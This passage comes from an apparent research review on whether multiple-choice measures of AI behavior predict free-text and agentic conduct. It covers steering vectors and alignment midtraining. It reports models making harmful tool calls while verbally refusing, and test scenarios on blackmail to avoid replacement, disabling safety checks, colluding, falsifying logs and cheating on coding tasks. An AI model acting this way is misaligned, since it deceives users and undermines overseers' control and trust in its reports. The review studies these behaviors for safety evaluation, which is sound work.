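A model that never refuses would score zero in the last two columns, so a low figure there doesn't mean that a model is safe. The share of a model's refusals that came with a forbidden call is more useful, because it shows how far to trust a refusal. Under a third system prompt, which encouraged tool use, that share was 79.3% for GPT-5.2, 7.2% for Claude, and between 34% and 53% for the other four models. With the safety prompt, it ranged from 1.0% for Claude to 31.3% for DeepSeek.

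The benchmark scored the model's final message, after all its tool calls had ended, so some of these models may have opened the records, recognized the problem and then declined to pass anything on, rather than refusing and acting at the same time. Claude's advantage came largely from avoiding tools, as it made no tool calls in 74% of sessions with the neutral prompt. In sessions where a model used at least one tool, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time.

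*Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on harmful workplace requests phrased as ordinary instructions, such as a request to show only male job candidates. The 194,400 trials varied the language, the social pressure on the model and the system prompt. Models made a substantive tool call in 16,822 trials. A judge model classified 8.57% of these as a "say-do gap", meaning that the model made a harmful call but also refused or raised an ethical objection.

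The rate varied widely between models. It was 50.4% for Llama 4 Scout and 37.6% for Llama 3.1 8B, but only 0.5% for Mistral Large, which made more than 500 such calls. Several other models had no cases, although some of them made very few calls. Three models made no substantive calls, so their rate is undefined.

The overall rate is uncertain too. When the researchers checked the judge against one human rater on 83 Portuguese cases, the rater agreed with only two-thirds of the judge's say-do gap labels, though the judge also missed some gaps. Correcting for these errors gives an estimate of 12.9%, with an interval from 4.9% to 24.1%. When Bonás and colleagues replayed the calls in a simulated company, 69% of the say-do cases changed the company's records or settings.

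Say-do gaps made up less than 1% of all trials, and in 86% of the substantive calls the model complied without objecting. Checking only the text would therefore have caught most of the harmful calls in this benchmark. It would have done much worse for Llama 4 Scout, so developers need to measure the gap for each model separately.

### What changes besides the format

At least some of these gaps have causes other than the difference between short answers and actions. In the competition experiment, the short measure was which outcome a model ranks higher, while the behavioral measure was the quality of an essay. A person who prefers one charity to another might also write equally well for both. The economic tests and the games differ in how many motives are involved and in whether the model has to plan around other players.

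In DelegationBench, the judging task shows the model a specific action and lists asking for permission as an option. In the tool task, the model has to work out an action for itself, and asking is not listed as an option, although a tool for asking the user is always available. Any of these differences could reduce how often the model asks. The three models tested could follow rules, since they made the right decision at least 97% of the time when a written policy stated exactly what to do. Pochampally suggests separating the causes by changing one feature at a time on the same ambiguous scenarios.

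To test this with Dana's script, a developer could ask the model whether it should alter a correct script that the user blames for bad figures, first with lettered options and then as an open question. The developer would then give the model the same complaint and access to the script, once with a reminder that it may ask before editing and once without. If the model edited the script only when the reminder was missing, the reminder would explain the gap between its answers and its actions better than the format would.

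Such a test would also need an intervention. The system prompts in the tool studies are interventions and had large effects. The safety prompt in *Mind the GAP* raised the share of sessions without a forbidden call by 15 to 42 percentage points, and explicit ethical instructions in Lumen-bench cut the share of trials with harmful actions from 13.6% to 2.8%. But a score can improve for the wrong reason. The prompt that encouraged tool use made DeepSeek look safer, raising its share of sessions without a forbidden call from 21% to 50%. This happened mainly because the model made about half as many tool calls of any kind.

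Neither study measured whether a multiple-choice score changed with the model's actions. Both prompts also addressed the model's conduct directly, so their success provides little evidence about changes aimed at a short-answer score. Training experiments are more relevant to that question. Some midtraining studies include agentic tests, and safety training on chats can leave agentic behavior unchanged.

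## Steering experiments that tested both multiple choice and free text

Most of the studies so far compared formats without changing the model. Steering experiments change the model, and a few of them measured the effect in both multiple choice and free text, so they test transfer directly. Nearly all of these use contrastive activation addition (CAA), which Panickssery and colleagues introduced in 2023. CAA builds its steering vectors from multiple-choice items, so we would expect it to work on similar items, and free text without answer options is the harder test.

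### How contrastive activation addition works

A language model processes each token in a series of stages called layers (32 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2). After each layer, the model's state at that token is a long list of numbers called an activation. CAA searches these activations for a direction that corresponds to a trait.

Take Dana's question about typical rents, with the mean as option A and the median as option B. The researcher makes two copies of it, one ending with the letter A (the sycophantic answer) and the other with B. Everything before the letter is the same. The researcher runs the model on both copies, records the activation at the letter in one chosen layer, and subtracts the second activation from the first. The average of these differences over N items, usually several hundred, is the steering vector:

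v = (1/N) Σ (h_i⁺ − h_i⁻)

Here h_i⁺ is the activation for the answer to item i that displays the trait, and h_i⁻ is the activation for the opposite answer. Suppose each activation had only two numbers. If the activations for one item are (3, 1) and (1, 2), their difference is (2, −1). If the activations for another item are (2, 4) and (1, 1), their difference is (1, 3). The average of the two differences is (1.5, 1).

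When the model answers a new question, the researcher adds a multiple of this vector to the activation in the same layer, at every token after the user's prompt:

new activation = old activation + αv

In the example, a multiplier α of 2 adds (3, 2). A positive multiplier pushes the model toward the trait, and a negative one pushes it away.

The difference between Dana's two copies also includes the difference between the letters A and B, which has nothing to do with sycophancy. If t is the trait part and m is the letter part, an item contributes t + m when A is the trait answer and t − m when B is. The letter part therefore cancels if each letter is the trait answer equally often.

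### Why it might fail on a paragraph

When the model reaches the answer letter, both options are already in the prompt and it only has to pick one. The vector could therefore represent something like "the option that agrees with the user", which means little in free text, where there are no options.

Choosing a letter is also a single decision, while writing a reply to Dana takes hundreds, each influenced by the text already written. Steering strong enough to change the chosen letter may not change the reply's first sentence, and if that sentence recommends the median, the rest will probably support it. Researchers also tend to choose the layer that works best on multiple-choice items, which may not be the best one for free text.

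There is also some reason to expect steering on multiple-choice answers to affect free text. When Panickssery and colleagues made a model begin its reply with a particular answer letter, it usually went on to justify that answer, even when it would normally have disagreed with the user. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, interpret this as evidence that the model "decides" how to behave at the letter. If so, the activation at that letter should also influence the text that follows. But this evidence covers only replies that begin with an answer letter, unlike ordinary replies.

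### The first free-text results

Panickssery and colleagues tested both formats. For free text, they removed the answer options from items not used to build the vectors, and wrote new questions for sycophancy. GPT-4 then rated how strongly the replies showed the trait, using 50 replies per condition. The table gives the average ratings, out of 10, for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model with multipliers of −1, 0 and 1.

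| Behavior | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic reward (preferring a smaller reward now) | 0.20 | 1.65 | 4.38 |
| Corrigibility | 2.30 | 2.82 | 4.70 |
| Survival instinct | 4.28 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Hallucination | 2.60 | 3.28 | 3.84 |
| Sycophancy | 0.26 | 0.58 | 1.26 |
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.94 |
| Refusal | 4.60 | 4.62 | 4.62 |

Five of the seven behaviors moved in the intended direction both when the researchers added the steering vector and when they subtracted it. Refusal did not change, and coordination rose in both cases. These figures therefore do not support the paper's summary that steering worked in free text for all seven behaviors.

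The detailed multiple-choice results are for the 13-billion-parameter model, so the comparison between formats is only rough. In that model, the average probability of the refusing answer was 0.56 with the vector subtracted and 0.86 with it added. For sycophancy, the figures were 0.56 and 0.60, both below the 0.63 measured without steering. Steering therefore had a strong effect on refusal only in multiple choice, and on sycophancy only in free text.

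Tan and colleagues extended the work to 40 sets of items but used only multiple choice. Although they acknowledged that free text was the setting that ultimately mattered, they left it out because it is hard to score objectively and because earlier work, including that of Panickssery and colleagues, had found that the two formats generally correlated. That was a reasonable shortcut in 2024, but the earlier results covered few behaviors, and refusal was already an exception.

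### What a reliable test needs

In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) objected to this shortcut. They argued that a test of steering should use open-ended generation, account for the probabilities the model assigns to its words, allow comparisons between behaviors, and include an unsteered baseline.

Their main example is a corrigibility item in which the developers want the model to speak more formally and ask whether it authorizes the change. The researchers gave Llama 2 a system prompt telling it never to let users change it, and steered it toward corrigibility. With the options present, the model chose "Yes". Without them, it replied that it could not change its tone "without proper authorization", although the developers had just asked it for that authorization. This is the cleanest kind of comparison because the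 content, model and vector were the same in both formats. But it is a single pair of randomly sampled replies, so it shows that steering can fail without the options but not how often it does.

Another of their examples shows that free text can also hide an effect. They steered the model toward short-term thinking and asked whether it wanted a new car now or a better one in a year. The model wrote that it would prefer the "latter" option, even though steering had made a short-sighted answer much more likely. "Latter" and "immediate" each had a probability of 0.39 at that point, while without steering none of the ten most probable words was short-sighted. Another random draw could have produced the opposite answer. A judge who reads one reply per prompt will miss shifts like this unless there are many prompts.

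Pres and colleagues therefore tested how steering changed the probabilities Llama 2 assigned to prewritten text. For each of 50 open-ended prompts, GPT-4 wrote one continuation displaying the trait and one opposing it. The corrigibility vector made the opposing continuations slightly less likely without making the corrigible ones more likely. The vector for short-term thinking made both kinds less likely. These results are less favorable to steering than the GPT-4 ratings in the table above, where those two behaviors moved the most. However, Llama 2 might never produce the continuations GPT-4 wrote, and the researchers say their test only partly meets their own requirement for open-ended generation.

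### How Far Can You Steer?

Raj ran the most careful recent test, applying CAA to four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5). He tested the same seven behaviors as Panickssery and colleagues. For each model and behavior, he built the vector from one set of items, chose the layer and multiplier on a second, then fixed these choices and measured the effect on a third. The multiplier had to keep the estimated loss of accuracy on three standard knowledge and reasoning tests within a limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points.

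This produced 109 steering settings. Across them, the effects on the items used for selection and on the held-out items had a rank correlation of 0.945, and the average gains were almost the same (12.5 and 12.4 percentage points). Random vectors of the same length and vectors built from the same items with shuffled trait labels had almost no effect. The multiple-choice effect is therefore real and depends on the trait labels. But the held-out items were also multiple-choice items from the same collections, so the correlation is not evidence that the effect carries over to conversation.

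Raj tested that separately for three behaviors, using the settings with the 3-point limit. Each model answered 24 open-ended prompts per behavior under negative steering, no steering and positive steering, and a judge model scored the replies from 0 to 4. The first three columns of figures show his average scores across the four models.

| Behavior | Negative | None | Positive | Directional effect | Shared effect |
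|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 | 0.71 | −0.23 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 | 0.13 | −0.24 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 | 0.00 | 0.22 |

The last two columns split the results into two parts with simple arithmetic. If S₊, S₀ and S₋ are the scores under positive, no and negative steering, then

directional effect = (S₊ − S₋) / 2

shared effect = (S₊ + S₋) / 2 − S₀

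The directional effect is the change steering is meant to produce, while the shared effect occurs whichever way the researcher steers. The split is approximate because Raj chose the positive and negative multipliers separately, so steering may be stronger in one direction than the other.

Steering changed sycophancy in the intended direction, and this directional effect was three times the size of the effect shared by positive and negative steering. For refusal, the shared effect was larger than the directional one, so even positive steering, which was meant to increase refusal, slightly reduced it. Steering had no directional effect on hallucination, which increased slightly whether the models were steered toward it or away from it.

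The same vectors were also tested on unfamiliar multiple-choice questions, using 150 two-option items from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. They moved scores in the intended direction in seven of eight cases. This suggests that the hallucination result was due more to the change of format than to the change of subject. However, the gains on TruthfulQA were only 4 to 9 percentage points, and a test with 24 prompts per model could easily miss an effect that small.

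The size of a multiple-choice effect was not a good predictor of the free-text effect either. Raj also built separate sycophancy vectors from the politics items and the language research items. On new items about the same subject, positive steering raised the multiple-choice score by only about 1 percentage point on average, and negative steering lowered it by about 7. Both are well below the average of 12.4 points across all his settings. Yet sycophancy was the only one of the three behaviors that responded properly in free text. The free-text test used vectors built from both subjects together, so this comparison is only suggestive.

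Llama 3.1 sometimes failed to finish its reply within the limit of 4,096 tokens, a failure that could not have appeared in multiple choice. This happened on 7 of 24 prompts when Raj steered it away from refusal and on 5 of 24 when he steered it toward hallucination. He left these prompts out of the averages for every condition, so the table covers only prompts on which the steered model finished its reply.

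Each average in the table is based on 89 to 96 replies, enough to make the sycophancy result fairly convincing. The small differences for refusal are much less certain, particularly because Raj didn't compare the judge's ratings with human ratings.

### Vectors built from written text

If steering vectors work poorly in free text because they are read at an answer letter, vectors built from written answers should work better there. Im and Li (2025) partly tested this in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*. For multiple choice, they built vectors from answer letters in the usual way. For free text, they put a full written answer after each question and read the activation at the answer's last token.

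They tested seven behaviors in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, including four that Panickssery and colleagues had also tested. The multiple-choice figures below are the average probability of the answer that displays the trait, and the free-text figures are GPT-4's ratings out of 10.

| Behavior | Multiple choice, negative | Multiple choice, positive | Free text, negative | Free text, positive |
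|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 23% | 88% | 9.60 | 10.00 |
| Corrigibility | 24% | 86% | 4.76 | 7.04 |
| Coordination with other AIs | 14% | 69% | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Self-awareness as an AI | 14% | 65% | 8.40 | 9.16 |
| Survival instinct | 22% | 62% | 4.41 | 5.30 |
| Wealth seeking | 28% | 64% | 8.46 | 8.90 |
| One-boxing | 32% | 65% | 5.58 | 8.24 |

(One-boxing is a choice in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about whether to act as though someone has already predicted your decision.)

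Im and Li present the free-text results favorably because, of four ways to build a steering vector, averaging the differences worked best for four behaviors and second best for the other three. This ranks the methods but doesn't show how well the effects transfer to free text, which depends on how far the scores moved. Most moved by less than a point. Behaviors that responded more in multiple choice tended to respond less in free text, with a rank correlation of −0.46, though seven behaviors are too few to establish that pattern.

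The judge's instructions called for high marks for accepting shutdown in the survival instinct row and for indifference to money in the wealth seeking row. The paper doesn't mention reversing these scores, so the small gains in both rows may be in the wrong direction.

The test also shows that a developer who chose a steering method by its multiple-choice results could pick one that does much less in free text. One alternative to averaging is to train a classifier to tell the activations of trait answers from those of opposite answers, then use its weights as the vector. For corrigibility, the multiple-choice probability moved by 42 percentage points between negative and positive steering with the classifier's vector, and by 61 with the averaged vector. The free-text rating moved by 7.58 points with the classifier's vector, and by 2.28 with the averaged vector. The comparison isn't perfect,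 since Im and Li tuned the multipliers for multiple choice but fixed them at 1 and −1 for free text.

They also prove that the average difference is the single vector v that, when added to the activations of opposite answers, brings them closest to those of trait answers in mean squared distance. Minimizing the average of ‖h⁺ − h⁻ − v‖² by setting the derivative to zero gives v equal to the average of h⁺ − h⁻, which is the CAA vector. But the proof covers only activations at the token where the researcher reads them. It doesn't cover the hundreds of tokens that the model writes afterwards, which may be why the classifier's vector could do better there.

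*Persona Vectors* (2025) did not use multiple choice. It instructed models to display or avoid a trait such as sycophancy, hallucination or "evil" in their replies, averaged the activations over the tokens of each reply, and used the difference between the two sets of replies as the vector. A judge model then scored the trait in steered replies. The vectors changed what the models wrote, so steering can affect free text despite the weak results in other studies. But because the paper both built and tested its vectors in free text, it can't show whether a multiple-choice score would have predicted the result.

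Steering vectors that don't come from answer letters can also fail in free text. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B answer a Big Five questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, then answer ordinary questions in the style of each character's self-description. They used linear regression to find the directions in the model's activations that best predicted the characters' trait scores.

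In the main forced-choice test, the model had to pick the five statements that fitted it from a list of five extraverted and five introverted ones. With the best vector, stronger steering steadily shifted its choices from introverted to extraverted. But the researchers saw little change in its free-text responses when it described a difficult decision or dealt with an unhappy customer.

This contrast is weaker evidence than it looks. Frising and Balcells read the free-text replies themselves but did not score them, and one of their prompts asked for the primary colors, which gives the model little chance to show personality. They also describe adding the vector only at the last token of the prompt, whereas CAA adds it at every token the model writes. Adding it once may be enough to influence a multiple-choice answer, but the effect may fade over a paragraph.

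Their most useful finding is that steering had no effect on the forced choices, at any strength, when they added a description of an extraverted character to the prompt. So even within multiple choice, a vector can lose its effect when the prompt contains text about the same trait. Conversations contain a lot of such text, like Dana's remark about her 20 years in the business.

### Traits that are hard to steer in any format

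Studies that steer many traits find plenty whose multiple-choice scores barely change, which leaves little effect to transfer to free text. Tan and colleagues measured steerability, which they define as the average change in the logit difference between the two answers when the steering vector's multiplier goes up by 1. Across their 40 sets of items, some traits had a steerability close to zero. For several traits, adding the vector made the trait answer less likely on nearly half the items.

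The answer letters explain part of this. Tan and colleagues had balanced which letter marked the trait answer, so the letters' effect on the steering vector should have canceled out. But models were often easier to steer when the trait answer had a particular letter, and that letter varied by trait. It was B for one set of corrigibility items and A for a set about self-awareness. An ordinary preference for one letter changes the starting score, but this bias also changes how far steering moves it. An intervention could therefore raise the average score mainly through items where the trait answer is B, and there is no reason to expect such a gain in free text.

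Steerability across the sets of items was similar in two quite different models (rank correlation 0.77). This suggests that steerability depends more on the trait and its items than on the model.

Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) noticed in *Where to Steer* that the best layer for steering varies from item to item, so they trained a small network to choose a layer for each one. The multiple-choice items covered 13 behaviors. In Llama 2, the average steerability with a fixed layer was 1.26. On Dana's item, an effect of that size would raise the logit difference from 0.4 to 1.66 and the sycophancy score from 0.60 to 0.84. Choosing a layer for each item raised average steerability to 1.50 and the share of items that moved in the intended direction from 75% to 85%.

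Gadgil and colleagues also report gains in open-ended generation, but their test is closer to the one by Pres and colleagues than to a conversation. They took prompts about truthfulness and safety, each paired with a good and a bad reply, and measured whether steering made the good reply more likely relative to the bad one. A judge model read the steered replies only to rate fluency, repetition and coherence. With a fixed layer, steering worked in the intended direction on 64% of the truthfulness prompts in Llama 2 and on 48% of the safety prompts, the latter no better than chance. Choosing the layer separately for each prompt raised these figures to 65% and 56%.

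Those percentages are lower than the 75% for multiple choice, but the behaviors are different, so format may not be the reason. In the study, a better choice of layer usually helped in both settings, which gives mild support for using multiple choice to compare versions of the same steering method.

The prompt mattered here as well. When the researchers told the model in the user's message that it lacked the trait, the share of multiple-choice items that moved as intended fell to about 70% in Llama 2 and 69% in a Qwen model. For openness, the Qwen model's average response was in the wrong direction. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* found that prompting generally did better than steering. One reason may be that a prompt can address the situation directly, while a fixed vector pushes the same way whatever the user has written.

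### Which traits carry over

The evidence is strongest for sycophancy. Steering shifted it in the intended direction in both studies that had a judge score it in free text, although Raj's figures are averages across four models and may hide differences between them. Steering also clearly shifted corrigibility in the two studies that had a judge rate it, but the likelihood test by Pres and colleagues was less favorable. Myopic reward had the largest free-text effect in Panickssery and colleagues' table, but only one study had a judge score it.

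Steering hallucination worked in the early study of Llama 2 but not on average across Raj's four models. Refusal is the clearest failure. It was among the easiest behaviors to steer in multiple choice, but three studies found little or no intended effect in free text. Steering also hardly changed coordination with other AIs in free text.

Some of these failures may have occurred because scores were already near the limits of the scale. Models almost never expressed a wish to coordinate with other AIs, so there was nothing for negative steering to remove. In Im and Li's test, refusal was already close to 10 under negative steering. But this can't explain the refusal results in general. Panickssery and colleagues recorded an average refusal score of 4.62 out of 10, which could have moved in either direction but stayed about the same. In Raj's test, refusal had room to rise from 2.62, but positive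 steering lowered it.

Taking the steering vector from an answer letter is probably not the main cause either. Panickssery and colleagues took it from letters, while Im and Li took it from written answers, and both steered the same layer of the same model. The gap between positive and negative steering for corrigibility was 2.40 points with letters and 2.28 with written answers. For coordination it was 0.36 and 0.22, and for refusal 0.02 and 0.40. If letters were the main obstacle, written answers should have helped much more. However, the two studies used different vector lengths and prompts, and Im and Li still read only a single token at the end of each answer. Averaging over a whole reply, as in *Persona Vectors*, might make more difference, but none of these studies compared all three methods on the same traits.

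Damage to the model explains the hallucination result better. Raj's settings were within his accuracy limits, but they still lowered scores on a set of school math problems by an average of 10 percentage points and made the models worse at predicting ordinary text. A slightly damaged model will get more facts wrong whichever way the vector points, which matches the pattern in the table. The damage affects multiple-choice scores less because the model only has to favor one of two prepared answers, without producing the facts itself.

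Damage could also weaken refusal, if refusing depends on safety training that any disturbance tends to disrupt. That would explain why refusal dropped under both positive and negative steering, but nobody has tested it directly. One test would be to add random vectors of the same length as the steering vectors during free-text generation. Raj ran this control in multiple choice, where random vectors did almost nothing. If random vectors did reduce refusal and increase hallucination in free text, the shared effects in his results would have little to do with either trait.

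Sycophancy may carry over between formats because both depend on the same part of the model. Chen and colleagues found that largely the same attention heads drive agreement with a user's wrong answer whether or not the question has options. Agreement can also appear in almost any sentence of a reply, so constant steering has many chances to take effect, whereas a refusal usually depends on the first few words and a factual claim depends on what the model knows. This explanation is plausible, but it was devised after the results were known. A fair test would use it to predict which new traits will transfer.

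The free-text scores in these tables also come from models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, most released in 2023 or 2024, and larger models could respond differently. Steering leaves the weights unchanged, so what the model learned in training can counteract the vector. An intervention that changes the training itself avoids this problem, and its effects might carry over more evenly between multiple choice and free text.

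## Midtraining on documents about AI behavior

Some of the text language models train on describes AI systems that deceive people or seize power. A model that later acts as an AI assistant might copy this behavior, an effect researchers call self-fulfilling misalignment. If so, documents about well-behaved AIs should help. Developers can add them during midtraining, the stage between pretraining on general text and training as an assistant. For Dana's question about rents, they would add thousands of articles and stories about an AI that tells a mistaken letting agent to report the median.

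Steering vectors usually come from multiple-choice items, but midtraining documents look like ordinary news reports, papers and fiction. So even a better multiple-choice score shows that the effect of training has carried over to a different kind of text. In 2026, several groups tested how much further it carries over, from questions about the situations in the documents to conversations and tasks with tools.

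### Documents matched to the test questions

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (January 2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying only the training text about AI. They tested the models on 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. The aligned action respects the developers' intentions and human oversight, while the misaligned one usually gives the model more power, freedom or security. In one scenario, a model designing its successor can either give it the goals the developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals.

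For 2,671 of the scenarios, the researchers generated documents about an AI in a similar situation. Each of these scenarios had about 2,800 documents in which the AI chose well and about as many in which it chose badly. The documents usually gave the AI's reasons for rejecting the alternative. The other 1,503 scenarios came from a textbook on AI safety and had no matching documents. The documents made up about 1% of the training text for the models that received them.

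The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The first two columns of numbers are for the models before assistant training, and the last is for the same models after it.

| Change to the training text | Matching documents | No matching documents | Matching documents, after assistant training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 31% |
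| Documents about misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Documents about aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% | 13% |

The aligned documents had a large effect that was just as strong on the textbook scenarios, so the models had not simply memorized answers to particular questions. But the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote both sets of scenarios in the same two-option format and on similar themes, so the textbook scenarios are still close to the training documents.

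The models in the table received the documents throughout pretraining and midtraining. When Tice and colleagues added aligned documents only in midtraining, misaligned choices fell even further at first, to 6%, but rose to 24% after assistant training. Models that received misaligned documents from the start ended up choosing the misaligned action less often than the unchanged model (27% against 35%), while a model that received them only in midtraining chose it more often (45%). The researchers suggest that later training may remove bad behavior more easily if a model was exposed to it early.

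Other results suggest that the effect is fairly narrow. The documents hardly changed the models' Big Five scores on a separate multiple-choice personality test. Stories about kind and loyal AIs, including public-domain novels rewritten to add an AI companion, improved the scenario scores much less than the targeted documents did. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that the similarity between their documents and their test may be the main reason for the difference, although much of the stories' text was also about plot and scenery.

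### What the multiple-choice score can show

Tice and colleagues asked each question in four wordings and both option orders, then averaged the eight results to limit the influence of wording and order. With most of their prompts, the base models favored the first option between 40% and 60% of the time.

A bias of that size can't explain the main result. Suppose a model picks the first option without regard to its content on a share b of questions, and on the rest chooses the misaligned action at a rate m. Over both orders, it picks the first option at a rate of (1 + b)/2, and its misalignment score is

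b/2 + (1 − b)m

If it picks the first option 60% of the time, b is 0.2. A score of 45% then implies that m is about 44%, so the bias moved the score by only about one point.

The formula also shows why a starting level of 45% is hard to interpret. A model that chose entirely by position would score 50%, as would one that answered at random. The unchanged model may have had only weak preferences, or strong ones that canceled out across scenarios. The aligned documents clearly gave the models a preference for the aligned option, but the models may not have strongly preferred the other option beforehand.

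The researchers also trained every model on multiple-choice questions, including a billion tokens of them in the midtraining text and repeating this material during assistant training. Without this training, some of the differences in score could have come from how well each model handled the format. Because every model received the same training, it can't explain why the aligned documents lowered the score. However, it gave the models far more experience of picking answers than of taking the kinds of action the answers describe.

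To check the benchmark itself, the researchers gave it to GPT-5.2, a much stronger model. It chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when asked what a misaligned AI would choose. The intended answers are therefore obvious to a strong model. But a model could recognize the intended answer and still act differently, so these results don't show that choosing it predicts good behavior. Song and colleagues found a similar problem with personality questionnaires, whose items make it clear which trait they measure.

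In a more informative check, the researchers fine-tuned their models on subtly harmful advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports. As in earlier research, this made the models' free-text answers harmful on unrelated topics. The models also chose the misaligned action much more often on the benchmark. So at least one intervention, though a drastic one, shifted free-text and multiple-choice answers in the same direction. The models that had received aligned documents started with much better multiple-choice scores but were not consistently more resistant to this fine-tuning.

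Tice and colleagues call their two-option scenarios simplistic and note that realistic tests would require long contexts and tools, which models of this size cannot handle. They also left out reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily to train models to reason, so the documents' influence might not survive a modern training process.

### The same documents in a larger model

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* filled both gaps. The researchers made three versions of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, OpenAI's small reasoning model from 2025. One was trained on 230,000 of the aligned documents from the earlier study (about 340 million tokens), another was trained on the same number of misaligned documents, and the third skipped midtraining. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics,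 coding and reasoning questions, and ended up about equally capable. They received no safety training, which could have hidden or distorted the documents' effect.

On the original multiple-choice scenarios, the version trained on aligned documents scored best, as expected, followed by the version trained on neither set of documents and then the version trained on misaligned documents. The differences were smaller than in the earlier study, partly because all three versions already scored well. They were even smaller on the textbook scenarios, which suggests that effects can weaken as the questions move away from the subject of the documents, even when the format stays the same.

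OpenAI then ran seven tests that it groups as chat evaluations. In one, the model wrote the next reply in real ChatGPT conversations of a kind that tends to elicit deception, and another model checked the first model's reasoning for deception. Others tested whether the model followed OpenAI's published rules for model behavior, removed safety checks to improve a system's efficiency, or blackmailed someone who threatened to replace it.

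The models did not rank in the same order as on the multiple-choice test. On five of the seven tests, the model trained on aligned documents and the one trained on misaligned documents scored similarly. The aligned-document model did better on the blackmail test, while the misaligned-document model did better on a set of difficult questions about human well-being. Both did at least as well on every test as the model trained without these documents, and substantially better on those two.

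In the agentic tests, the model either had a chance to break rules secretly or got coding problems that it could pass only by cheating. The version trained on aligned documents behaved best on tests of collusion between agents and falsifying logs, but worst on a test of checking long documents. The three versions' average scores across all the agentic tests did not differ significantly.

### Why the misaligned documents matter so much

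Training on aligned documents improved both the multiple-choice score and the chat scores. Training on misaligned documents lowered the multiple-choice score but improved chat behavior about as much, so the chat improvement was mostly not due to the good example set by the AIs in the documents. Without the misaligned version, a developer would naturally have concluded that the multiple-choice improvement carried over to chat.

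The same arithmetic used in Raj's steering experiments can separate directional from shared effects here, with aligned and misaligned documents in place of positive and negative steering. The scores below are invented to show the general pattern. Higher scores mean better behavior.

| Test | Aligned documents | No documents | Misaligned documents | Directional effect | Shared effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
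| Multiple choice | 96 | 94 | 90 | 3 | −1 |
| Chat | 80 | 70 | 80 | 0 | 10 |
| Agentic tasks | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 |

A developer who relied on multiple choice would rank the misaligned version last, even though it ties for first in chat. The multiple-choice score depends on which action the documents portray, but the chat score reflects something both sets share.

OpenAI suggests that the shared factor is the subject matter, since both sets discuss at length what an AI might do wrong. This could make these issues more salient to the model and help it learn good behavior during reinforcement learning. It would also fit the odd result in the smaller models, where early exposure to misaligned documents led to fewer misaligned choices after assistant training. Alternatively, both sets may have made the model better at noticing that it was being tested.

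The experiment can't rule out that any extra training on documents would have helped. The version with no documents skipped the stage, so it differed from the others in the amount of training as well as the subject. A fourth version, trained on 340 million tokens about gardening or medieval history, would have tested this. I would not expect documents on these subjects to reduce blackmail, but the comparison would take little compute next to the rest of the experiment.

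The group that produced the original documents published a more favorable interpretation. They pointed out that the multiple-choice differences persisted through heavy reinforcement learning, and that the documents improved behavior in chat, especially early in that training. They also noted that both sets of documents improved behavior on some of the agentic tests closest to the documents' subjects. They had put the dataset together in about three days to answer a narrow question, and expected better documents to do more.

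The two groups disagree less than this suggests. The reply accepts that there was no broad improvement on agentic tasks, and that misaligned documents mostly helped as much as aligned ones. Why the documents work may not matter to a developer who only wants better chat behavior, but it matters to anyone using the multiple-choice score to predict that behavior, because the score fell in a version whose chat behavior improved.

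The chat and agentic tests differ from the multiple-choice scenarios in both subject and answer format, so either difference could explain the failure to carry over. OpenAI did not put the original scenarios to the models as open questions, which would have helped isolate the effect of format. The results also come from only one model and one set of documents, and OpenAI notes that 340 million tokens may have been too few.

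### How later training can undo the effect

Training on documents can change a model's free-text answers in the intended direction, at least for a while. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 3,000 documents that associate AI assistants with compassion for animals. A judge model scored its written answers to 26 questions about animal welfare. The model scored 77%, compared with 40% for one trained on question-and-answer pairs with similar content. This advantage disappeared after further training on 5,000 unrelated examples.

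The comparison favors the documents, because the model was trained on about 5.1 million tokens of them but only 0.19 million tokens of answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote the documents and was also the judge, so it may have scored familiar phrasing higher. Neither problem explains why the advantage disappeared. That result matters more to a developer, because assistant training normally follows midtraining.

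In September 2026, Baines, Bostock and colleagues reported a much larger test of later training in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*. They invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns trading crews to voyages. They trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter, a set of rules about which crews are qualified and whose turn it is. They trained others on documents about dispatchers who always pick the cheapest crew. Because the world is fictional, the models could not have learned its rules anywhere else.

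After general assistant training, the researchers fine-tuned each model on 8,192 example decisions. In the basic version, the charter and the lowest price always pointed to the same crew, so the examples taught the task without showing which rule determined the choice. The researchers then tested the models on voyages where the two rules disagreed. GLM-4.5-Air (about 110 billion parameters) usually applied the rule from the documents it had received, following the charter 90% of the time after the charter documents and picking the cheapest crew 92% of the time after the price documents.

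The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with cases in which the dispatcher broke the charter to save money. The model with the charter documents now followed the charter only 13% of the time, despite midtraining on 190 million tokens of text about it. The reverse experiment had a weaker effect, cutting the other model's preference for the cheapest crew from 92% to 46%.

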